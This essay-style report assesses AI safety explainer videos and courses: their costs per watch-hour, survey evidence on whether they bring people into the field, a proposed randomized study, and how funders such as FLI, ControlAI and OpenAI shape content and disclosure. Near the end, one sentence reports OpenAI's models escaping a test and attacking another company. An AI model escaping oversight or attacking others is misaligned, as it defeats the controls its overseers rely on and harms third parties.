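There is hardly any public data on how many people finish a course. BlueDot gives totals for the people it has trained, from over 5,000 on one page to 12,000 on another, but not what share of people who start a course finish it. Learners can create accounts to track their progress, so BlueDot probably has the figures for its self-paced courses. If it published them lesson by lesson, other teachers could see where people give up.

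### Keeping a reading list current

Old reading lists stay in use for a long time. The introduction to BlueDot's older lesson on goal misgeneralisation defines that term by a system's behaviour, and inner misalignment by what the system has learned internally. A later note in the lesson swaps the two definitions, so a beginner who relies on the note will learn the terms the wrong way round.

Copying a curriculum saves volunteers a lot of work, but it makes such mistakes harder to fix, because the copies don't change if the original course corrects a lesson or removes a video. TAISI, a group in Toronto, based its autumn 2025 fellowship on a near-copy of BlueDot's alignment curriculum. A student-run course in Christchurch, New Zealand, described in *I made an AI safety fellowship*, also used BlueDot's materials, with about nine people attending each week.

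Instructors don't seem to have published their reasons for dropping particular videos. BlueDot Impact has rebuilt its AGI Strategy course since the version that assigned the *AI 2027* film, and the new course has a lesson on the Hugging Face incident. A dated note explaining each removal would let groups that copied the old list know whether a video was wrong, out of date or merely too long.

Text is easier to keep current than video. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1*, a self-paced introduction, already covers OpenAI's mathematical results from autumn 2026. Teachers who assign older material can add their own comments. The Australian notes include a comment to students that the 2024 article behind the three videos "has held up well", and a warning that discussions of human extinction can be distressing.

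Links need checking too, because a creator can delete a video or make it private at any time. Subtitles need checking because automatic ones often get technical terms wrong. An error like "Jama" for the model name "Gemma" would mislead a deaf student and anyone who searched for the name. A corrected transcript solves this problem and gives the class exact wording to compare with the paper.

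## Reach, cost and evidence of entry into AI safety careers

The makers of explainers mostly have to judge their work by views, watch time and cost. These figures measure how much attention a video got, but it is much harder to find out whether that attention led anyone to work on AI safety.

### What an hour of watching costs

AI in Context's first film, about *AI 2027*, had 8.9 million views and 1.4 million watch hours by December 2025. Its producers put the cost at about $160,000 including staff time, or $0.11 per hour watched. The channel's film about Grok cost about $174,000 and had 419,000 watch hours, and the producers put its cost at $0.39 per hour watched.

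In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) estimated that people spent 578,733 hours on all its content in 2024, including its podcast and website. People spent more than twice as many hours watching the first film.

An hour of watching may be worth much less than an hour of reading, though. The producers think that viewers are less likely than readers to be the people they want to reach, and less engaged. On the other hand, more of the viewers would never have found 80,000 Hours otherwise. The producers' estimates of what a watch hour is worth run from 1/3 to 1/300 of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours site. To get the cost of the equivalent of one reading hour, divide the cost of a watch hour by its value:

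$0.11 ÷ 1/3 = $0.33

$0.11 ÷ 1/300 = $33

If an hour of watching is worth 1/3 of an hour of reading, the film's watch time was worth about 467,000 hours of reading, three times the site's total for 2024. If it is worth 1/300 of an hour, the watch time was worth about 4,700 hours, or 3% of the site's total.

The producers wrote that even the worst case compares well with other programmes that 80,000 Hours considers worthwhile. The public figures make this look less certain. A commenter on 80,000 Hours' summary of the review divided the organisation's whole budget by its engagement hours and got $18 an hour for 2024. At that rate, the film was good value only if a watch hour was worth more than about 1/160 of a reading hour. The comparison is rough because the budget also pays for career advice and a job board, and most of the hours were podcast listening.

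The high end of the range is a hundred times the low end, and counting views more precisely won't narrow it. That would take data on who watches and what they do afterwards, and the producers acknowledged that they didn't have good data on either.

### The quality-adjusted viewer-minute

Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to compare channels on a single scale. They started with viewer-minutes (one viewer-minute is one minute of video watched by one person) and multiplied them by three judgements of quality:

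quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

They then divided the result by the cost in dollars.

Qa, the quality of the audience, is 1 for a random sample of humanity and higher for people with more influence, more money or an important career choice ahead of them. Qf measures how well a video conveys its message and how important that message is, compared with an average Robert Miles video, which scores 1. Chen and Abramovitch call this fidelity, but it doesn't measure whether a video's claims match its sources. Qm runs from −1 to 1, depending on how much the person doing the calculation agrees with the message. A donor who most wants viewers to change careers, and values a call to pause AI half as much, would give a video calling for a pause a Qm of 0.5.

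This formula does not directly penalise false statements. A donor who liked the message of Drew Spartz's "murder" video could score it highly despite its title.

For Miles, Chen and Abramovitch estimated 31.6 million viewer-minutes at a cost of $1 million, or 31.6 per dollar. They gave Miles's audience a factor of 12. Qf is 1 by definition, so if the donor also agrees fully with the message:

31.6 × 12 × 1 × 1 = 379 per dollar

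With the factor of 4 that they gave Rational Animations' audience, Miles's figure is 126 per dollar. They thought good channels produced about 150 to 300 per dollar, so the choice of factor alone moves Miles from above that range to below it.

Their broader conclusion, that these videos get attention cheaply, is more likely to be right. They calculated that a dollar buys about 8 viewer-minutes when spent on promoting a YouTube video, and would buy 10 if spent on paying people the world's average income to watch. Miles's videos get more viewer-minutes per dollar than either, even before any adjustment for quality.

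The factor of 12 came from Abramovitch's conversations with about 50 people, most of them at social gatherings and a shared workspace in San Francisco. When asked which AI safety YouTubers they knew or watched, everyone named Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of the videos. One critic replied that Miles was the earliest AI safety YouTuber and one of the few who appear on camera, so the name comes to mind easily.

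A bigger problem is that very few of a channel's viewers may enter the field, even if most people in the field watch it. If 900 of 1,000 safety researchers named a channel they had watched, and that channel had a million viewers, those researchers would still be fewer than one in a thousand of its viewers.

### Corrections to the figures

The estimates also changed a lot when creators checked them. One creator, who posts short clips on TikTok, pointed out that the estimate of viewer-minutes was about ten times too low and that the cost should be $8,000 instead of $24,000. These corrections raised the creator's score from 18 to 389 per dollar.

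Abramovitch objected that the lower cost left out weeks of unpaid work, an omission that would let creators look efficient for a while just by not paying themselves. Abramovitch put the cost at $26,000, and the creator then calculated a figure of 160 for the longer period. The creator had called the 389 quality-adjusted but described the 160 as plain viewer-minutes, and compared both with the same 18, so the three numbers may not measure the same thing.

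Other corrections were smaller. Chen and Abramovitch first used public grants to estimate Rational Animations' spending at about $3.5 million, but the channel then told them it was $4.4 million. They assumed that people watch a third of a podcast, but viewers watched an average of 12% of the TikTok creator's most viewed podcasts. The cost of the *AI 2027* film is also uncertain. Chen and Abramovitch put it at $126,000 and the producers put it at about $160,000, mainly because they valued staff time differently.

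When channels differ tenfold, a 25% error hardly affects their ranking, but a tenfold error in viewer-minutes can decide it. Chen and Abramovitch published their spreadsheet and invited people to change the numbers, which is how people found some of these mistakes.

### From watching to acting

The same creator wrote *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, which argues that viewer-minutes are the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. It repeats a commenter's point that the hundredth minute someone watches probably matters far less than the first. It proposes counting how many viewers follow a video's call to action.

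A Siliconversations video from May 2025 about emailing politicians led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least 2.5 emails per 100 views. A Rational Animations video made with ControlAI had 1.4 million views, but the creator believes it produced far fewer emails. Siliconversations had spent the entire video asking people to write to politicians.

The share of viewers who acted could be lower than 2.5%, because some people may have sent more than one email. People can also send a ready-made email in 17 seconds without understanding the argument behind it, so a video that explained nothing could easily score higher than a careful one. *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* also acknowledges that a video may be the first step in a career change that takes years, which counting emails would miss.

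Applications to courses are closer to a career than emails are. Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, reported what BlueDot Impact paid for advertisements on several sites:

| Site | Cost per click | Cost per application | Cost per accepted application |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | £1.67 | £75.83 | £227.59 |
| Twitter | £0.20 | £136.82 | £345.30 |
| Reddit | £0.17 | £1,574.55 | – |

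Reddit advertisements had the lowest cost per click, but an application from Reddit cost about 20 times as much as one from LinkedIn. An advertiser who compared only cost per click would have wrongly spent the whole budget on Reddit. Judging videos only by cost per view could lead to the same mistake, although someone who has watched half an hour of explanation may behave differently from someone who clicks on an advertisement.

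80,000 Hours had a similar experience on a larger scale, spending $4.8 million over two and a half years on social media advertisements and sponsorships of YouTube videos. According to 80,000 Hours, the results generally met or exceeded its expectations, but an analysis in 2025 suggested that the advertisements were not attracting promising people as cheaply as it wanted. It cut this spending and put more into its own content, starting with video. It had not yet chosen how to measure the success of its new video programme, so it could not have known whether its own videos would do better.

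One small piece of evidence about Miles's channels comes from MATS, an AI safety research fellowship whose summer 2023 programme was mentioned on his YouTube and TikTok. MATS staff wrote that they had "yet to see a massive influx of applicants" from these mentions and a Twitter post. But they wrote this before applications closed, and one mention of a fellowship is a poor test of the effect of years of explainers.

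### What people say brought them in

No published survey seems to give the share of people in AI safety who credit an explainer video with bringing them into the field. The largest surveys are about effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has led many people into AI safety.

Respondents to the 2024 EA Survey chose the one place where they first heard of effective altruism. Personal contacts were the most common answer (17.9%), followed by 80,000 Hours (15.8%). Only 2% of men and 0.4% of women chose a video other than a TED talk. 80,000 Hours reports that 59% picked it when people could select every factor that had been important for getting involved, and that 34% named it among the largest influences on their ability to do good.

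Those answers combine the organisation's website, podcast, career advice and videos, so they can't be credited to any one of them. They also depend on who took the survey. Of the respondents, 18.5% reached the survey through 80,000 Hours, and excluding them lowers the 59% to about 53%.

The grantmaker Open Philanthropy ran a survey closer to the subject between September and November 2020. It invited about 200 people, most of whom worked on or were interested in reducing risks to humanity's long-term future. One prompt was "Tell us about how you first learned about EA/EA-adjacent ideas," and Open Philanthropy sorted the written answers of 217 people. A friend, relative or other personal contact had played some part for 36% of them. About 4% named a class at school or university, and about 2% named podcasts.

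The survey was conducted too early to show much about explainer videos. The median respondent first encountered these ideas in 2015, the year of Miles's stamp collector video and two years before his stop button video. Respondents were typically about 20 at the time, and Open Philanthropy's advisers usually noticed them two to four years later. With the same delay, many students who first heard about AI risk from AI in Context in 2025 wouldn't appear in such a survey before 2027.

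In 2022, 80,000 Hours asked its users, "How did you first hear about effective altruism?" Of those who answered, 61% already knew about effective altruism when they found 80,000 Hours. Another 14% chose "Other", and their common explanations included sponsored mentions by YouTubers such as Ali Abdaal and Tom Scott. This shows that YouTube reached some people who later engaged with 80,000 Hours, but through sponsored mentions rather than explainer videos. A separate question about how people had found 80,000 Hours got few answers, apparently because of a software fault.

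How organisers find respondents can determine a survey's results. AI Safety Support, which helped people enter the field, surveyed people interested in AI safety in early 2021. In a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, an organiser estimated from the timing of responses that half of the respondents came from Miles's audience. If the organisers had asked who introduced respondents to AI safety, Miles would have done extremely well because so many of them were recruited through him. The estimate suggests that Miles reaches people interested enough to answer questions about working in the field, but it doesn't show how many of them went on to work in it.

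Other surveys cover people already involved in AI safety. MATS (2026) describes a 2025 alumni survey in which 123 respondents reported what the fellowship had done for them, most often improving their research skills or their CV. The published results don't cover what first interested them in AI safety. *Your specific attitudes towards AI safety* describes a plan to put that question to about 100 people already engaged with the subject, and to compare their first exposure with the arguments they now found convincing. That would have been useful, but it would have left out everyone who watched a video and lost interest.

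### Why these surveys can't show cause

People forget how they got interested in something, or remember a version that makes a better story. Open Philanthropy put about 15% of its respondents in more than one category, partly because they couldn't remember or didn't explain which source came first. If Miles is right that people name the most respectable source they can, surveys will understate the influence of videos. But people may also remember a presenter's face more easily than a web page, which would lead surveys to overstate it.

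Surveys of people in the field also miss those who never entered it or who left. *How to become an AI safety researcher*, based on interviews with eleven researchers, warns of this survivorship bias. The missing people include those whom an explainer bored or scared off and those who decided to build more capable AI instead. Three alumni reported working on AI capabilities in an earlier MATS survey, but answering was voluntary, so there may have been others.

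Most people also have several influences. Respondents to the EA Survey picked 3.7 important factors on average. Someone might see a Miles video at 17, forget it, join a university group at 20 because a friend did, and then take a BlueDot course. This person could be counted as a success for all three, though perhaps none of them was enough alone.

The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison group, and BlueDot Impact's 2022 course shows how much this can matter. *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports that 18 of the 342 people on the course already worked on AI safety when they were accepted, and 123 did by early 2024. BlueDot compared people's earlier career plans with their later survey answers and estimated that only about 20 of the 105 newcomers would not have been working in the field without the course. That estimate is BlueDot's own judgement of its course. Crediting a video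 with every viewer who later entered the field would probably exaggerate its effect even more than crediting the course with all 105 newcomers, because watching a video takes much less commitment than joining a course.

Asking people what would have happened otherwise is better than asking only what they remember. 80,000 Hours (2014) asked an early group of users, "Has engaging with 80,000 Hours caused you to significantly change your career plans?" It told them to be "brutally honest"; 66 said yes and 139 said no. It then asked what they had intended to do before and after, so that staff could check whether the change was significant. Video-makers could use the same questions, but viewers can't observe what they would have done without the video.

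### A study that could measure the effect

Researchers could get a much better answer by choosing at random who watches the explainers. They might recruit students in computing, mathematics and public policy who have no plans to work on AI safety. Half would watch three hours of alignment explainers, and the rest would watch equally good videos about another subject, such as pandemics. Before and after watching, everyone would answer questions that require them to use an argument, like the one about the two library machines.

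For the next three years, the researchers would record who applied to a course and who took a job in the field. BlueDot already traces its alumni through public profiles and surveys. Whoever records the outcomes shouldn't know which videos each student watched. The comparison should include everyone assigned to each group, even students who stopped watching after ten minutes, because those who finish are probably the ones who were already interested.

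The study would have to be large, because few people change careers. Suppose 0.5% of the comparison group entered the field and the explainers doubled that to 1%. The researchers would need about 4,700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the explainers raised the figure only to 0.6%, the researchers would need about 86,000 in each group. A study of course applications could be smaller, because applications are more common. Detecting an increase from 5% to 7% would take about 2,200 people in each group.

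Paying 9,400 students $15 each would cost $141,000, before staff and follow-up costs, but the study's result could justify or rule out a lot of spending. AI in Context's first film cost slightly more, at $160,000. If one in 100,000 viewings of the film led to a career in the field, it brought in 89 people at about $1,800 each. The published figures are also compatible with it having brought in none.

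A cheaper version would use the advertising that organisations already buy. 80,000 Hours could promote a film in a random half of 200 university towns, and BlueDot could compare the number of applications from each half. YouTube would recommend the film in the other towns too, so the comparison would probably underestimate the film's effect.

Course organisers could ask every applicant which explainers they had seen and when. The answers would be better evidence than the recollections of people who had already succeeded, because applicants would have had less time to forget and would include people who never got a place or a job. The answers still wouldn't show what caused anyone to apply. Anyone who follows up with the applicants should also count those who go on to build more capable AI.

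## Who pays for explainers, and where education becomes advocacy

Most AI safety channels don't earn enough from advertising to cover their costs, and Chen and Abramovitch found that they rely on donations to keep running. A fairly small group of donors therefore has a lot of influence over which explainers get made. Some of these donors want people to understand the risks from AI, some want a particular law passed, and many want both.

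### Grants, sponsorships and fellowships

Some donors support a whole channel. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave Rational Animations $2.785 million, according to Chen and Abramovitch. The FTX Future Fund, which drew on Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency fortune until his exchange collapsed in 2022, gave another $400,000. Together, they gave at least 72% of the $4.4 million in grants that the channel reported. Robert Miles received about $300,000 over three years from the Long-Term Future Fund.

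A donor who supports a whole channel influences it mainly by choosing it and deciding whether to renew the grant. When most of the money comes from one foundation, this influence can be large even if nobody there reads the scripts.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to build superhuman AI, funds individual projects through its Digital Media Accelerator. By April 2026 the program had funded 30 projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. On its *Digital Media Accelerator* page, FLI suggests projects such as a series of explainer videos or a newsletter about new safety papers. Since September 2026, FLI has prioritized content about the industry's "race-to-replace", harmful incidents and loss of control.

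The page doesn't mention any right for FLI to approve scripts, and it requires creators to disclose FLI's support. But it also describes AI companies as "recklessly racing" to build systems they can't control, so a creator who thinks the danger is exaggerated probably wouldn't apply.

FLI also runs a political campaign, Protect What's Human, which it launched in February 2026 with an initial budget of up to $8 million, more than the accelerator would spend in six years. The campaign's recruiters look for builders, teachers, parents and veterans, and accept people with few followers, according to 虎嗅网's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a Chinese article whose title means "Who is making us anxious about AI". Recruits post material that follows a common outline and are paid 10 to 15 working days later.

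ControlAI pays other creators to reach their audiences. Its own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. An episode it sponsored on SciShow, Hank Green's popular science channel, drew 1.8 million. ControlAI also lobbies the US Congress for a global ban on developing superintelligent AI, and has briefed more than 100 members and staff since mid-2025.

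Other sponsors have more modest aims. Lebedev, who presents Palisade Research's long film, lists $35,000 from FLI, and $120,000 from BlueDot for three videos promoting its courses. The BlueDot videos, at $40,000 each, are close to ordinary advertising, except that the courses are free.

The Frame Fellowship trains people who already have an audience. Its first 11 fellows, chosen from more than 150 applicants, spent eight weeks in San Francisco in early 2026. At least 60% of what they made in that time had to be about AI's effects on society, which could mean workplace automation or catastrophe. More than half of them later got funding or contracts from groups including FLI and ControlAI. A fellow who hopes for such a contract has a reason to make videos these groups will like, whatever the fellowship's rules.

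Austin Chen, who co-founded Frame, had suggested a creator fellowship in the same article that estimated how cheaply videos get attention. A pitch from Mox, a shared workspace in San Francisco, called such a fellowship an opportunity for "attention arbitrage". Chen was planning to raise money for more videos, which is relevant to judging the estimate but doesn't make it wrong.

A residency in Berkeley called Plz Don't Kill Us has a stricter condition. It gives up to 100 creators free housing and food in exchange for posting about existential risk every day, according to Winsome Marketing's *Grimes, AI Doom, and a Berkeley Residency*. A creator who decided halfway through that the risk was small would have to keep quiet about it or give up the housing.

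### Four tests for advocacy

Education can take outside money without becoming advocacy. *Everybody Who Isn’t “Viewers Like You”* (2026), a post on the blog 4 gravitons, points out that American public television has long taken money from government departments, foundations and companies that want children to learn particular things. The physicist who writes the blog thinks this is fine because the programmes teach settled facts.

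That defence applies to some AI safety videos. For example, it is true that the CoinRun agent ran past the coin, no matter who pays for the animation. But the defence doesn't apply to the claim that AI will probably kill everyone, which informed people dispute. Four questions can help viewers and teachers decide what kind of video they are watching.

A funder's control over a film depends on whether it can change the script. A foundation that first sees the film when the public does has much less control than a sponsor who writes the script. A sponsor with the right to approve the script has some control even if it never asks for a change, because the writer knows it might.

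A sponsor credit in a video's description reaches few viewers, and even a spoken credit may not help much if nobody explains what the sponsor wants. "ControlAI sponsored this video" sounds like an advertisement for software, while "ControlAI, which lobbies for a ban on superintelligence, sponsored this video" makes the sponsor's goal clear.

A video has to present the opposing view in a way that people who hold it would recognise. Naming Yann LeCun as a doubter isn't enough; the video has to give the doubters' best reasons in words they would accept.

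When a video gives viewers an email to send to a politician, its makers have already decided what viewers should think. Recommending a book or a course leaves viewers some room to disagree, though either can be one-sided too.

Makers of explainers also differ in what they count as success. Muller's team scored its physics videos by how many questions students could answer. Wilson ran a pilot study of a three-minute article on superintelligence and reported that 52% of readers became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks and 56% became more supportive of federal regulation. Those measures are sensible for a campaign, but a misleading article could score just as well on them. Some groups are open about their purpose. AIGSI × AISGF's *Preventing AI from killing everyone* explains that telling the public about the problem "increases the cost of interference from irresponsible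 actors".

None of these questions settles whether a video is accurate. A campaigner can be right, and a neutral teacher can get the physics wrong.

### Three videos compared

AI in Context's film about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is closest to education. 80,000 Hours, a donor-funded charity, pays for the channel and makes its films, so it fully controls the script, but there is no hidden sponsor. The film includes other people's views of the book, and its makers explain where they disagree with the book. The film ends by sending viewers to a page where they can look for background, skills or opportunities.

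However, the film's publisher, 80,000 Hours, has become more openly political. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) asks its readers to post their views about AI repeatedly on social media, to write to, call and visit their representatives, and to send worried friends videos he suggests. Someone who comes to 80,000 Hours for an explanation may soon be reading campaign material that looks much like one.

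SciShow's episode "We've Lost Control of AI" is harder to classify. It credited ControlAI, so it passes at least part of the disclosure test. But SciShow and ControlAI don't seem to have published their agreement, so viewers can't tell whether ControlAI approved the script.

If one critic is right, the episode is weakest in its coverage of opposing views. The critic, writing at fromjason.xyz, claims that every source in it comes from Anthropic, ControlAI or the Center for AI Safety. A draft of the same critique, *Zebras all the way down*, objects that the Statement on AI Risk, a 2023 warning about extinction that many AI experts signed, leaves out how soon the danger might come and how AI would cause it. The statement shows that its signers take the danger seriously, but it doesn't give viewers any reasons to evaluate.

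ControlAI wants governments to ban the kind of system that Anthropic and its rivals are trying to build, so the critic goes too far in calling the three organisations "loosely affiliated" parts of one lobbying effort. But all three take the danger seriously, which still makes them a narrow set of sources for a science programme.

The Rational Animations video that ControlAI's Andrea Miotti co-wrote is clearly advocacy, because it was part of an effort to get viewers to email politicians. The channel disclosed ControlAI's role, so viewers had a fair chance to notice the advocacy. The same channel used mostly foundation money to make the explainer on specification gaming that BlueDot assigns, so teachers should apply the tests to each video rather than to the channel as a whole.

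### The offer Sabine Hossenfelder refused

On 5 September 2026 the German physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, known for blunt verdicts on other people's research, released a video about an offer she had turned down. According to 虎嗅网, a lobbying firm that wouldn't name its client offered her a large fee to warn that AI would destroy humanity. The firm had already written the script, chosen the papers to cite and decided how frightened she should look, and it left her little room to change the script. Hossenfelder added that other people pay for optimism about technology in the same way, and that most such deals never become public.

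4 gravitons describes a milder version, in which philanthropists from the effective altruism movement offered her an education grant. It argues that the pitch "would have been totally reasonable for other YouTubers" and that the philanthropists' only mistake was to pick someone whose audience pays for her independent judgement.

That defence works for an ordinary grant, but not for the offer that 虎嗅网 describes. A presenter who reads out a hidden client's script with a prescribed expression isn't teaching, even if they usually teach well. The offer would fail the first two tests whatever the script claimed.

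Nobody seems to have identified the firm or its client, so the story isn't evidence against FLI, ControlAI or any other particular funder. It is also one person's account, but it shows why viewers can't rely on a creator's past independence to tell who wrote a particular video.

### Paid creators on the industry's side

Opponents of strict AI regulation also spend heavily on persuasion. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections. Its backers include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). One of its groups spent about $372,000 on an advertisement supporting a Texas congressional candidate, and the advertisement never explicitly mentioned AI. Viewers can easily tell an advertisement like this from an explainer, but paid posts by influencers are much harder to spot.

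Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, concludes that more than 80 influencers on X probably took money to share articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. The influencers' links passed through a tracking address that appears to belong to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays creators for clicks, sign-ups and similar results. At least two dozen of the firm's campaigns were about AI, and only three of the promoted articles were cautious about it.

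Most of the posts had no label. One labeled post named Build American AI, a group that doesn't disclose its donors and has ties to Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Thousands of links follow the same route, which is good evidence for the network as a whole. The evidence about who paid for each campaign is weaker, because a tracking link identifies the marketing firm and not its client. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a watchdog critical of AI companies, but it has published its data for others to check.

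OpenAI has courted creators more openly. In August 2026 it took a group of them to "OpenAI Summer Camp", at a resort in New York's Hudson Valley where rooms can cost more than $2,000 a night. Coleman (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s summer camp for influencers backfires* that they had lessons on the company's newest tools and a session with a beekeeper. Critics asked why a company that depends on data centres that use so much energy was entertaining influencers at a nature resort.

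OpenAI described its influencer retreat as focused on education. It didn't answer when Business Insider asked whether it had paid the guests, covered their travel or required them to post, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI为网红举办奢华夏令营被批* (2026). SAN's *OpenAI influencer retreat sparks debate over AI, sponsorships and ‘selling out’* quotes one guest, Grace McCarrick, who wrote that she "didn't for one second consider it could be controversial".

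A lesson in using ChatGPT can be good education. The trip is more likely to affect what the guests leave out, because few people who accept a free weekend will then make a video about their host's water use.

### Disclosure rules and what they miss

Most disclosure rules are about selling products, but explainers mostly promote ideas. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission expects people who endorse a product to disclose any payment, gift or free trip that might affect how others judge the endorsement. A guest at OpenAI's camp who recommends ChatGPT should therefore mention the camp. It is much less clear whether the same rules cover a nonprofit that pays for a video about extinction.

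American election law leaves another gap, because campaigns have to report their spending but federal rules don't require paid influencers to label their posts. California's rules are stricter, and creators there could face penalties, according to the Associated Press' *California may fine content creators who don't disclose they were paid* (August 2026). One case involved the billionaire Tom Steyer's campaign for governor, which had paid 17 influencers at least $5,000 each, including one who received $400,000, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy* (Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley, 2026) reports that state officials investigated undisclosed posts and closed the case without fines.

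In the United Kingdom, people must be able to tell when something is an advertisement. The Advertising Standards Authority generally counts a creator's video as an advertisement if a brand paid for it and had some control over the content, which is close to the script test above. The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, expects creators to label paid promotion of a product even when the brand had no control. But consumer law doesn't usually cover the promotion of ideas, and the advertising code exempts material whose main purpose is to influence voters in an election.

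YouTube also requires creators to declare paid promotions, and it then shows a short notice at the start of the video. A sponsored episode clearly counts, but it is less clear whether a general grant to a channel does. FLI's requirement helps cover such grants, although FLI only asks for disclosure "in a manner appropriate for their platform", which could mean a spoken sentence or a line that few people read.

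Many creators would apparently skip disclosure if asked. *Pay to Say* (2026), by the ratings company NewsGuard, reports that 35% of the TikTok influencers it approached in a sting agreed to promote election candidates without revealing the payment. The offers had nothing to do with AI, but the result suggests that a sponsor couldn't assume other creators would refuse as Hossenfelder did.

Even honest disclosure doesn't necessarily protect an audience. In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, people guessed how much money was in a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. Advisers who had to reveal this exaggerated more than those who kept it secret, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. The experiment was very different from a YouTube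 film, but it is a reason to care about who controls the script as well as whether the credits name the sponsor.

### The critics and the replies

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Donald Trump on AI, blames public distrust of the technology on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". According to Fortune (2025), he described a $1 billion plot by effective altruist billionaires. He relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented hundreds of groups that want strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI and traces much of their money to a small circle of donors.

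Weiss-Blatt's point about concentration is fair, and Rational Animations' accounts illustrate it. But it doesn't follow that the donors created the distrust. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among possible worries about AI, below job losses and harm to human relationships. If the campaign had manufactured people's fears, existential risk should rank higher, since it is the campaign's main concern. Sacks also has a side in this, since he started his own AI super PAC.

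Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the movement's most influential donors, were early investors in Anthropic, and the industry's super PACs argue that the regulation the movement wants would favour that company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that safety advocates aren't raising the alarm to help AI labs, but he also saw "a real risk" that many of them are too close to the companies to propose anything that would hurt them much. A Coefficient Giving-funded video about Anthropic's research could easily mention Moskovitz's investment.

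Other critics want more regulation and think that talk of extinction hinders it. The linguist Emily Bender argues that companies use such talk to draw attention away from environmental damage and labour exploitation, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, adds that these stories impress investors. AlgorithmWatch says the subject can crowd out others because extinction, if it is a real possibility, "dwarfs the significance of all other problems".

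Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, worries about the audience. After she shared a sceptical thread about a researcher's doom-laden resignation from Anthropic, many anxious people messaged her. She is right that frightening people does harm, and that pollution and fake nude images are already hurting them. But she writes that the industry's apocalyptic claims rest on "literally nothing", which is hard to accept after OpenAI's models escaped a test and attacked another company.

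Merve Hickok, who leads the Center for AI & Digital Policy, objects on more practical grounds that funding for the two rival camps has polarised the field. She thinks policymakers now see AI safety as something to embrace or resist, just when AI's effects on civil rights need their attention. A funder could partly address this by paying for videos about discrimination without requiring them to connect the subject to superintelligence.

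The funders reply that the public needs to hear about the danger and that creators are the way to reach people. Miotti speaks of a "massive awareness gap". Ben Cumming of FLI points to supporters as politically different as Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders. Some creators also cover subjects that the funders might have neglected. Janet Oganah, a Frame fellow, said being in San Francisco "makes you realize who is not in the room". Her TikTok audience is about 70% women, and she mostly covers AI as it relates to work.

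Green replied that he wants his viewers to hear a range of views, and pointed to unsponsored interviews on his own channel with Sanders, critics of AI hype and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He added that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", which may surprise people who know his views only from the episode "We've Lost Control of AI". The interviews show that ControlAI's money didn't buy his opinion, but they are on a different channel, and many of the people behind the episode's 1.8 million views will never see them.
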